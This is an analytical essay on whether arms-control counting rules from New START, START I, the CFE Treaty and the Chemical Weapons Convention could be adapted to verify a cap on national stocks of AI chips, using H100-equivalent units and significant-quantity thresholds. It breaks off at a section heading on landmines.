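# Scale and interchangeability: which arms-treaty counting rules would work for AI chips

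## How arms treaties count weapons, and what a limit on AI chips would count

A counting rule is a treaty provision that specifies which items count toward a limit and how much each one counts. The United States and Russia wrote such rules for the missiles, launchers and bombers that carry long-range nuclear weapons, most recently in the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, which ran from 2011 to 2026. A future agreement on artificial intelligence might set a similar limit on the specialised processors, or AI chips, that a country may hold. Could states keep that limit the way the United States and Russia kept theirs?

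Whether New START's counting rules would work for AI chips depends on the rule. The treaty used several, and some relied on facts about missiles that aren't true of chips: missiles are few, large, owned by governments, and in service for decades.

### New START's three limits

New START allowed each side at most 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers with a nuclear role. "Deployed" means, roughly, ready to launch. These missiles and bombers could carry at most 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Each side could also own at most 800 launchers and bombers, loaded or empty. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or heavy truck that a missile is fired from. The third limit guarded against "break-out", as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains. Without it, a side with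 several hundred spare silos could have stayed under 700 for years and then quickly filled them.

Both sides met the limits by February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty by the five years that its text allowed. Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022. Its foreign ministry blamed Western sanctions and flight bans, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty altogether. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep observing the numerical limits for one more year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. The same article quotes an assessment that the warhead limit may have been slightly exceeded during parts of 2024. Inspectors with access to the missiles might have been able to confirm whether it was.

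Washington never formally answered the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would respect the ceilings for as long as the United States did, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The two governments had reportedly also discussed an informal six-month understanding; a Kremlin spokesman confirmed those discussions, but US officials did not. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no mention of an arms-reduction agreement, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The ceilings now depend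 on voluntary restraint, and verification has stopped.

### One missile, from the factory to the scrapyard

To see how that machinery worked, take a single solid-fuelled Russian ICBM, built while the treaty was in full operation.

Before this missile existed, each side had given the other a baseline declaration, a full inventory of its missiles, launchers and bombers by number, type and location. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that this detail makes false figures easier to catch. If Russia reports a figure for every base, a visit to one base can expose a false figure, whereas the United States would need to know about many of Russia's missile sites to catch a false national total.

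New START applied to the new missile once it left the factory. Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before the missile left the plant at Votkinsk and again when it arrived, so that American satellites could watch for it. Both sides tracked the missile in a shared database by its unique identifier, in practice a serial number. The INF Treaty of 1987 and START I of 1991 had gone further. Under those treaties, some 30 monitors lived and worked beside missile assembly plants on the other side's territory, three plants in all. They measured, weighed or X-rayed outgoing objects big enough to hide a restricted missile. New START's negotiators dropped this monitoring, reportedly because it cost a lot and was not very useful.

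Suppose the missile first goes into storage. It doesn't count toward any total there, because New START did not limit non-deployed missiles, although it confined them to specified facilities and let inspectors check that they had not been deployed. Later a crew loads the missile into an empty silo, and Russia has to send a notification. If the missile carries four warheads, the total of deployed missiles and bombers rises by one and the warhead total rises by four. The launcher total stays the same because it already included the empty silo.

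START I, by contrast, treated most ICBM launchers and every submarine launch tube as "considered to contain" a missile until the launcher was eliminated, and it credited each missile with a set number of warheads. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists some odd results. After the United States retired its Peacekeeper missile, the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did 96 tubes on four converted submarines, although they could no longer hold a ballistic missile.

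New START's negotiators mostly replaced these assumptions with a count of actual warheads, but they made an exception for bombers. Neither side normally keeps weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would have found nothing to count. The treaty instead counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though it could carry up to 16 or 20. Sixty bombers took up 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed but had room for 960 or more.

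American inspectors could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to facilities that could hold only non-deployed ones. At an ICBM base they picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end under a soft cover that hid the design of the warheads but not their number. If Russia had declared four warheads on that missile and the inspectors counted five, the United States would have had a compliance question to raise. One extra warhead is less than a tenth of one percent of the 1,550 limit and would hardly matter militarily, but it would contradict the figure Russia had declared for that specific missile, and measurement error could not explain the difference.

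Russia also reports when it removes the missile from its silo for maintenance. The missile and silo then no longer count as deployed, but the silo still counts toward the limit of 800 until Russia converts or eliminates it by the steps in the treaty's protocol. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) describes these steps as far less demanding than START I's. The two sides still disagreed over them. In 2019, Russia's ambassador in Washington said that his government would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States had dealt with Russia's complaints about American conversions.

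Inspectors visited only declared sites, as Baker notes, while satellites and presumably spies searched for missiles hidden elsewhere. Satellites cannot detect AI chips, so a chip treaty that borrowed these inspection rules would need another way to find undeclared ones.

### Ten conventions

The walk-through, together with what START I did differently, yields ten conventions that an agreement on chips could copy, change or leave out:

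1. A complete baseline declaration, in which each party reports its full inventory when the agreement begins.
2. A unique identifier on every counted item, recorded in a shared database.
3. Notification of every change: an item made, moved, installed, removed, converted or destroyed.
4. An on-site count, in which inspectors compare what they find with what the other party declared for that place.
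5. A single discrepancy treated as a compliance question, with no margin of error.
6. A fixed value for each type, such as START I's set number of warheads per missile or New START's one warhead per bomber. It saves the parties from measuring every item.
7. Portal monitoring at factories: permanent inspection of everything that leaves through the declared exits.
8. A restriction on transfers. Counted items stay with the party that declared them, and New START barred both sides even from basing theirs abroad.
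9. Counting until elimination by a set procedure, so that an item does not leave the books merely because its owner has stopped using it.
10. A fixed numerical ceiling.

New START did not fully apply all ten conventions. It had no portal monitors, and it kept fixed warhead values only for bombers. A treaty can drop a convention if something else serves the same purpose. At Votkinsk, advance notice and satellites replaced the portal monitors. This was possible because a missile in transit is big enough to see from orbit.

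### What a limit on chips would count

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU family. Accelerators sit in servers, often eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A cluster is a large group of servers connected by fast links so that they can work together on one job, such as training a large model.

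A treaty could limit the number of chips, servers or clusters. Clusters are the easiest to find because they need buildings and a great deal of power, but they are hard to count because an operator can split one or join two by changing the network. Servers are easier to count than chips, and an agreement might deem every server to hold eight accelerators, much as START I deemed silos to hold missiles. As under START I, the deemed number could be wrong, because some servers hold more or fewer than eight and an operator can take accelerators out. The chip is therefore the most natural treaty-limited item, meaning the object whose number the treaty restricts.

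Chips are unequal, though, and the usual remedy is to convert them into a common unit. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity: a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an H100. (8-bit operations work on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a coarse precision that is good enough for much AI work.) For a whole stock, with $n_i$ chips of type $i$ and a peak rate of $p_i$ for each,

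$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

Suppose a country has 20,000 older chips that run at half the H100's rate and 5,000 newer ones that run at two and a half times that rate. It owns 25,000 chips, with a total capacity of 10,000 + 12,500 = 22,500 H100e. If it replaces every old chip with a new one, it still owns 25,000 chips, but its capacity rises to 62,500 H100e. A limit on only the number of chips would allow the whole increase.

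The H100e is a fixed value for each chip type. Like the bomber rule, it has the weakness of being a convention rather than a measurement of use. The peak rate leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how much of that peak a training run gets.

Baker favours limiting hardware because the most compute-intensive AI development relies on thousands of highly specialised chips, and because the other two drivers of progress, algorithms and data, are harder to track. The supply chain for high-end chips is also more concentrated than that for uranium. But uranium is easier to detect. It emits radiation, and enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, whereas Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. Finding a chip also doesn't show what its owner is doing with it, since the same hardware can train permitted and forbidden systems.

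Baker had in mind rules on how developers train large models, checked through mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of activity. Inspectors would account for the chips to verify that those mechanisms were present and intact. A numerical cap needs no such mechanism, but verifying it depends entirely on the count. This difference affects how far Baker's conclusions apply to a cap.

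### Four differences, and Baker's qualified optimism

Accelerators number in the millions, while New START capped each side at 800 launchers and bombers, so any rule that applies to each item would be more expensive to carry out for chips. Accelerators are also interchangeable. Swapping one H100 for another does not change a country's capacity, so it is less clear than with missiles that anyone needs to track each unit. Trade adds another difficulty, because companies buy chips, resell them and rent out access to them, often across borders, while the items under New START belonged to the two governments that signed it. Chips also lose their value within a few years as faster ones arrive, which is awkward for a ceiling meant to last a decade or more.

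Baker concluded in 2023 that, with two preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than problems faced by nuclear verification systems that states adopted anyway and that worked. Researchers would have to develop acceptably priced ways to check hardware without revealing secrets, and states would have to set up an early, incomplete verification system that they could tighten later.

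Baker's historical evidence is that the strongest system in each of three families (safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Russian arms limits, and test bans) has had no known major failure. The US–Russian family matters most for a cap on chips, but its record is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep forces far above the limits. Baker himself calls these systems untested in that sense. A less encouraging precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. Its original system concentrated on declared facilities, and Iraq came close to a bomb by working in undeclared buildings next to them.

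Baker is more cautious about scale than his headline conclusion suggests. His rough estimates put the direct cost of inspections below, or very roughly level with, what states accepted for nuclear safeguards. They assume that the rules cover only compute-intensive work in data centres and that ordinary commodity chips cannot be used to evade them. In an appendix, however, he lists the amount of verification work among the points on which he cannot tell whether AI resembles the nuclear case. The stock of nuclear equipment was small enough for inspection to be affordable, and he writes that "it is unclear if the same will be true for AI."

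New START set a quota of 18 inspection visits a year for 800 launchers and bombers. The same ratio would mean 22,500 visits a year for every million chips. The comparison is crude, because inspectors visit sites, not individual items, and one data centre can house tens of thousands of accelerators. The work inspectors would have to do at each site depends on how many missing chips would matter.

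## How many items there are, and how large a violation must be to matter

New START allowed the two sides 1,600 launchers and bombers between them. Companies have sold roughly 20 million AI chips since 2022, more than ten thousand times as many. One missile matters far more than one chip, so that ratio overstates how much harder a chip treaty would be to verify. A fairer measure of scale is the total number of items divided by the number in the smallest violation that would matter. By that measure, the scale of a chip treaty could be smaller than New START's or hundreds of times larger, depending on how small a violation its drafters worry about.

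### Missiles in thousands, chips in millions

The ten conventions come from the strategic treaties, which counted only a few thousand items each. Treaties on conventional arms, chemical weapons and landmines dealt with much larger stocks. SALT I's 1972 interim agreement froze each side's missile launchers at roughly the number it had built or was building. The INF Treaty abolished all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so its figure is the number of missiles the two sides destroyed. START I and New START set ceilings.

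| Stock | What the figure covers | Both sides together, or worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs | About 4,100 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Missiles destroyed | 2,692 |
| START I (1991) | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers allowed | 3,200 |
| New START (2011) | Launchers and heavy bombers allowed | 1,600 |
| AI chips sold, 2022 to autumn 2025 | Physical chips | About 19.6 million |
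| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | H100e | About 20 million |

The chip figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates sales by quarter and by model. The entries in its January 2026 table add up to 20.7 million physical chips. They include 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2, but Amazon announced in February that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* now uses that figure. That correction lowers the total to about 19.6 million chips, with a capacity of about 17.3 million H100e. The last quarter in the table is incomplete. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e.

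The two totals are so close that readers can easily mistake one unit for the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI for a total of 20.2 million "chips", but almost certainly means H100e. The paper attributes 1.12 million of that total to China. In Epoch AI's table, the Huawei chips and the Nvidia models made for the Chinese market come to 1.09 million H100e, but about 3 million physical chips, because most of those models are much slower than an H100.

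Even a physical count needs a definition of "chip". Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. He was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package holds two. Epoch AI counts packages, which gives 3 million. If a treaty left the word undefined, two honest governments could declare totals that differ by a factor of two.

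### A stock that doubles in months

The strategic treaties covered stocks that were stable or shrinking, but sales of AI chips are growing so fast that a total can be badly out of date within a year. Epoch AI estimates from sales since 2022 that the capacity sold each quarter is growing 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its newer analysis, from October 2026, found that growth slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is still a doubling every nine months. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

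Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 800,000 of Google's TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Together they equal 2 million H100e, a tenth of the computing power that all companies had sold by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled during 2025, so companies sold about 13 million of the 20 million H100e that year. If they sell 2.5 times as much in 2026, they will add about 33 million and bring the total above 50 million by the end of the year. This is a rough extrapolation, and the 20 million figure is firmer because it is based on sales that have already happened.

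### An error of millions

Nobody has counted these chips. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue by an estimated price, so a modest error in the price changes the count a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the H100 and H200, which works out to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's own figure was 4 million chips sold for $100 billion, and both numbers look rounded.

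According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. Errors for different chip models and quarters partly cancel, so the world total should be more accurate than most of its parts. But an error of only 10% in the total would still be 2 million H100e. The correction for Trainium2 alone removed 1.1 million chips, more than 90 times the number of items in all four treaties combined.

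The figure also depends on whether it counts chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, but only about 12 million if it takes six. A treaty that capped only running chips would therefore have left 4 to 8 million H100e available for break-out. New START avoids a similar gap by limiting total launchers, including empty silos.

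None of this rules out a treaty, since a baseline declaration would replace the estimates with companies' own records. But the other side would have little to check the declaration against. American satellites could count Soviet silos in 1972, whereas an outside estimate of chip sales that could be off by 2 million cannot show that a country has left 100,000 chips off its list.

Koopmanschap and Barten try to narrow the gap by tracing chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to named companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound assumes that the sales total is right, but that total could itself be off by a million or more.

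### The significant quantity

New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so one missile is 0.14% of the limit. The same share of a stock of 20 million H100e is about 28,600 H100e. A single H100 is 0.000005% of that stock, and nobody could use it to do anything a treaty would be written to prevent.

Percentages are still a poor way to compare how much violations matter. One nuclear missile can destroy a city however many others its owner has. The danger from 28,600 H100e depends on what someone can do with that many chips.

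Nuclear safeguards faced this problem first. A plant that handles plutonium may hold it as powder or in solution, so inspectors have no items to count, and a missing gram is no threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore uses a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of a nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, this amount is measured in kilograms, while a large reprocessing plant can separate tonnes of plutonium a year. Inspectors don't have to account for every gram, but they plan their work to have a good chance of noticing if a significant quantity went missing.

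The same idea works for chips. If $S$ is the stock and $Q$ the significant quantity, the stock contains

$$N = \frac{S}{Q}$$

lots, each just large enough to matter. Twenty million H100e contain 200 lots of 100,000, 2,000 lots of 10,000, or 1.25 million lots of 16. New START's 1,600 launchers and bombers correspond to a $Q$ of 12,500 H100e. If only hidden stocks of 100,000 matter, the ratio is an eighth of New START's. If 16 chips matter, it is nearly 800 times New START's.

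$Q$ has to be measured in H100e, not in chips. By Epoch AI's conversion rates, 10,000 H100e could be about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 67,000 of its H20s, a model that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules.

The ratio understates the difficulty of verifying chips because a lot of 100,000 H100e, unlike a missile, can be spread across many sites. A country with 10 million H100e could hold back 1% at each of its data centres and end up with a full lot, without any single site looking far off. Nobody would notice unless the national total was accurate to within 1%.

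How large $Q$ should be depends on the purpose of the limit. If two governments want to keep either from pulling far ahead, a few percent of the permitted stock is probably reasonable, because a smaller excess would hardly change the balance. If they want to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, $Q$ is the number of chips needed for such a training run, which could be a very small share of the world's stock.

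### Thresholds in published proposals

Most published proposals have the second aim. They regulate AI development and do not cap national stocks, but their thresholds show how many unmonitored chips their drafters would worry about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical thresholds:

- Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would monitor any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s.
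- Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*, would require a licence above $10^{17}$ operations per second and prohibit anything above $10^{19}$.
- Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets both lines ten times higher.
- Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, limit only the total number of operations in a training run.

An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second, which allows a conversion into H100e. (At 16-bit precision the chip is half as fast, so the thresholds in operations per second would correspond to twice as many chips.)

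| Threshold | H100e | Lots in 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 1,250,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 50 | 400,000 |
| Aguirre, licence | 500 | 40,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 50,000 | 400 |

The lowest and highest thresholds differ by a factor of about 3,000, partly because they serve different purposes. An operator that exceeds a monitoring or licensing threshold may continue under supervision, but one that exceeds a prohibition threshold must stop.

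Limits on a whole training run, unlike limits on speed, imply a number of chips only once there is a deadline. If a run may use at most $C$ operations, and each chip sustains $r$ operations per second for $t$ seconds, the number of chips that reaches the limit is

$$Q = \frac{C}{r\,t}$$

Suppose that each H100 sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, for 90 days. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above $10^{24}$ operations, which about 320 H100s would reach in that time. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit of $10^{25}$, which would take about 3,200. Miotti and colleagues propose $10^{27}$, as does Aguirre, and reaching it would take about 320,000. Doubling the length of the run would halve the number of chips needed.

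The same arithmetic helps explain the threshold of 16 chips. That many H100s would need about five years to reach the prohibited $10^{24}$ operations, but only 18 days to reach $10^{22}$, the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring training. A country that hid 16 chips would have broken a monitoring rule without coming close to a prohibited run. For the prohibition itself, a $Q$ in the hundreds is more appropriate, which still divides the world's stock into more than 60,000 lots.

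### Why the thresholds keep falling

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a threshold that covers a dangerous capability today will miss it later unless the parties lower it. If the number of operations needed halves every year, a $Q$ of 100,000 H100e falls to 12,500 in three years, and a stock of 20 million H100e goes from 200 lots to 1,600, the number of launchers and bombers in New START. Capping the stock would not stop $Q$ from falling.

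A single server with eight B200s has a capacity of about 20 H100e, so it can already exceed the lowest threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten also mention training methods that need less communication between chips, which would let a violator spread one lot over several buildings. The H100e may also understate what newer chips can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An old stock and a new one with the same H100e may therefore not be equally useful.

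This argument applies to a fixed level of capability. If governments mainly fear that a rival will get ahead of everyone else, the amount of computing that matters depends on how much everyone else has, and it may rise over time. Koopmanschap and Barten also raise the possibility that restrictions on research could slow the fall in $Q$, but they leave it to future work.

### Violations too small to see

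A smaller $Q$ also makes hidden chips harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. The building would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that size and visible from above. At 1,000 H100e, the operator can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

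The evidence for a break at 10 megawatts is thin. It comes mainly from Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but its sample included only four of those. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

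Electricity records have the same problem. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is about what 100 H100e draw. Investigators looking for sites that small would also have to rule out millions of ordinary commercial buildings that use as much power.

The choice of $Q$ therefore determines how exact the count has to be. With a $Q$ of 100,000 H100e, inspectors can partly check the declarations independently, using satellites and power records, and the parties could agree to ignore small discrepancies. Treating a single discrepancy as a compliance question, as New START does, would only produce disputes over too few chips to matter. With a $Q$ of 16, two missing eight-chip H100 servers would be a violation, and the parties would have to rely almost entirely on the count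 to find it.

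## Treaties that counted tens of thousands to millions of items

Three treaties suggest that counting can work for far more items than the few thousand missiles covered by the arms treaties with the strictest inspections. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) covered about 200,000 tanks, guns and aircraft. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, eight countries destroyed millions of munitions, and under the Mine Ban Treaty, 94 countries destroyed more than 55 million landmines. All three treaties ran into trouble, mostly over items that someone had moved, reassigned, abandoned or never declared, and seldom because there were too many to count. This is a concern for AI chips because companies ship and resell them all the time.

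### Counting tanks by the regiment

Twenty-two countries signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. It set the same ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the area between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, or 78,800 items per alliance. The two alliances together declared about 201,000 items. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, they had to cut about 47,600 of these within 40 months. Because they could keep the rest, roughly three-quarters, the CFE Treaty is the closest of the three precedents for a cap on chips. The other two treaties are bans, which don't require a running total because almost any item found after the deadline is a violation.

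The day before the signing, delegates exchanged data books in Vienna's Hofburg Palace. The books listed weapons by type and by military unit, so inspectors at a base could compare what they saw with that unit's entry. The treaty used the term "object of verification" for a unit or depot that held weapons it limited, typically a regiment or brigade. The Soviet Union declared 71,645 weapons in fewer than 1,000 such objects, an average of more than 70 each.

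The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990), as reproduced by the University of Oslo, let countries replace one stored tank with another if they reported the number, type and location, so they did not have to follow each tank through its service life. When Moscow later promised to destroy certain equipment, it could destroy the same number of identical items instead. Tanks were therefore interchangeable under the treaty, much as H100s could be under a chip treaty, and later disputes were not about the identity of individual tanks.

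Inspectors didn't try to see everything either. Under the *Protocol on Inspection* (Federation of American Scientists), each country had to accept visits to 20% of its objects of verification in the first 120 days, 10% a year while it made its cuts, 20% again in the 120 days after that, and 15% a year from then on. Inspectors could also ask to search an area of up to 65 square kilometres anywhere else, but the host could refuse.

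Because the quota was a share of units, the number of visits depended on how many places held weapons and not on how many weapons there were. The same approach would suit large data centres. Pilz and Heim's estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts would mean 50 to 200 visits a year at the 15% rate, far fewer than the 22,500 per million chips that New START's ratio of visits to launchers would suggest. If the parties also worry about sites as small as 0.1 megawatts, the figure rises to between 1,500 and 4,500. That is a lot, though the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

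Counting by site works only if the parties agree on each site's boundaries. CFE inspectors expected to see whole installations, including areas shared by several units. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access* describes how some countries then redrew their site diagrams around single units, and escorts kept inspectors out of the shared areas. The same dispute would be likely at a data centre that rents halls to several companies.

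The treaty had a more useful rule for equipment in storage. Of an alliance's 20,000 tanks, at most 16,500 could be in active units. The others still counted toward the 20,000 but had to stay in designated depots, each with a continuous fence and no more than three gates. A country had to give 42 days' notice before taking tanks out, apart from a small allowance for maintenance. A chip treaty could apply the same rule to chips awaiting installation, of which there were 4 to 8 million H100e at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's figures. Owners would resist storing them for long, though, because chips lose value much faster than tanks do.

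### Fifty-seven thousand weapons go east

The Soviet figures in the data books differed greatly from those Moscow had given negotiators in July 1988. American officials told President Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items were missing, according to a history of the treaty's inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Soviet diplomats answered that the army had destroyed, exported or converted over 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. *Reduction Years* puts the total moved before the signing at more than 57,000 pieces of equipment.

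Moving the equipment out of Europe was legal because the treaty had not yet been signed, and the Soviet Union did have to bring its forces home from Eastern Europe. But *The CFE Treaty*, a US Senate document from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes part of the move to a wish to avoid destroying the equipment. American officials had earlier predicted that the Soviet Union would have to destroy about 100,000 items, but more than half of these were out of Europe by the time of the signing.

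The transfers also reduced the number of inspections NATO could make. Many Soviet units no longer held any weapons limited by the treaty, so the number of objects of verification the Soviet Union declared fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. Because the annual inspection quota was 15% of the declared number, it fell from 225 visits to fewer than 150. The United States had known about some of the transfers, but the loss of so many inspectable sites surprised its officials, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

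NATO governments held up ratification until June 1991, when Moscow promised to destroy 14,500 of the items beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. Inspectors could not go there, so the Soviet Union was to destroy them in view of satellites. Russia, which inherited the promise, fell behind. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general said the work was too expensive and that weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless. The parties accepted a new deadline of 2000 (Federation of American Scientists, *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*). Russia agreed to display the weathered vehicles with hatches and engine covers open and to let foreign experts look at them before scrapping.

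A chip treaty that covered only some countries would have the same gap, and the gap would matter more. Tanks beyond the Urals had to travel back before they could threaten Western Europe, and satellites had a fair chance of seeing them do it. But a company can use the internet to run its work in a data centre outside the treaty countries from the day the centre opens.

The episode also offers only limited reassurance about detecting undeclared chips. NATO noticed the gap because it had an earlier Soviet figure and its own estimates of Soviet forces, built up over decades. Even so, its high estimate of what was missing was twice its low one. Outsiders know much less about who holds which chips.

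### Tanks of the navy, and tanks of nobody

Moscow had also reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and given other equipment to a new coastal defence force. These transfers included 933 tanks in all. Moscow then argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces.

The treaty's counting rule covers every weapon of the listed types in the area, whichever organisation holds it, with seven exceptions, including weapons still in manufacture, in museums, awaiting export or used only for research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, the American government's commentary on the rule, puts the burden of proof on the country that claims an exception. The number exempted must also fit the country's normal practice, so a country that has kept 50 tanks for research for years cannot suddenly claim 500.

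The Soviet Union gave way in 1991 and agreed to count the naval equipment. Inspectors still had no routine access to it, because naval units were not objects of verification. Inspectors could request a challenge inspection, but the host could refuse, so part of the stock counted toward the limit but was hard to check.

The rule of counting items whoever owns them is worth copying for chips, because it would stop a government from lowering its count by moving chips on paper from its army to a friendly company. The test of normal practice is not worth copying, because when sales more than double each year, it is hard to say how many chips would normally be in transit, in testing or awaiting export. An exemption of 500,000 chips could be a violation or the result of a busy quarter.

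The Soviet Union then collapsed, and eight new countries had to divide up its weapons and its obligations. They agreed on a distribution at Tashkent in May 1992. The planned cuts they declared that December fell 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured vehicles short of the Soviet Union's obligation. Separatist forces held some of the equipment in the Caucasus and Moldova, fighting had wrecked some, and Russian troops had left some behind as scrap. No government would take responsibility for it. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted credit for tanks lost in their war with each other, but the treaty made no allowance for battlefield losses. By November 1994 the shortfall had fallen to 539 tanks but grown to 1,394 armoured vehicles.

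Tanks are hard to lose track of, and these were in a known region, but no government would answer to the inspectors for them.

Elsewhere the cuts went better, and by March 1995 NATO countries had made 90% of the reductions due that November and the eastern group 70%, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. Germany, which had inherited East Germany's arsenal, met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to allies. Simonet (2025) calls the treaty "defunct", but it ended because of political disputes rather than a failure to count. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023, after years of quarrels over NATO's enlargement and troop deployments.

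### Chemical weapons: counting at the furnace

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), which runs the inspections, a country with chemical weapons had to declare their locations, the total quantity and a detailed inventory. It also had to report any transfers since 1946 and submit a plan for destruction. Eight countries declared stocks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia had roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000.

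Countries held chemical agent in millions of shells, rockets and containers, but the OPCW counted it in tonnes. Its inspectors monitored the destruction continuously. Each shell went into a plant once and came out unusable, so nobody had to track it afterward. Countries had destroyed 97.26% of the declared stock this way by September 2019, according to the United Nations (2019). The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and the OPCW gives the final total as 72,304.34 tonnes.

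That total is exact to ten kilograms, but it covers only what countries declared. The OPCW and many governments have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks. An omission of a tenth of one percent would be about 72 tonnes, and even careful monitoring of the destruction would not reveal it. When one country has left old weapons on another's territory, the OPCW has to establish whose they were before anyone pays for the clean-up, and the weapons are often too decayed to handle safely.

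Andersson Sundén and his co-authors still think the OPCW is the best institutional model for an AI inspectorate, partly because of how it works with industry. They would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and send inspectors when something looks wrong. They note that the analogy is limited because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Another limit they note is that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the convention's 1997 procedures still largely work.

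For a cap, the civilian use of chips matters mainly because no owner will hand them over for destruction while they still earn money. Inspectors therefore can't conveniently count chips as they are destroyed. They could more easily count them in the few factories that make advanced chips. That count would show how many chips exist, but not where they went.

### Landmines: 55 million items and almost no inspectors

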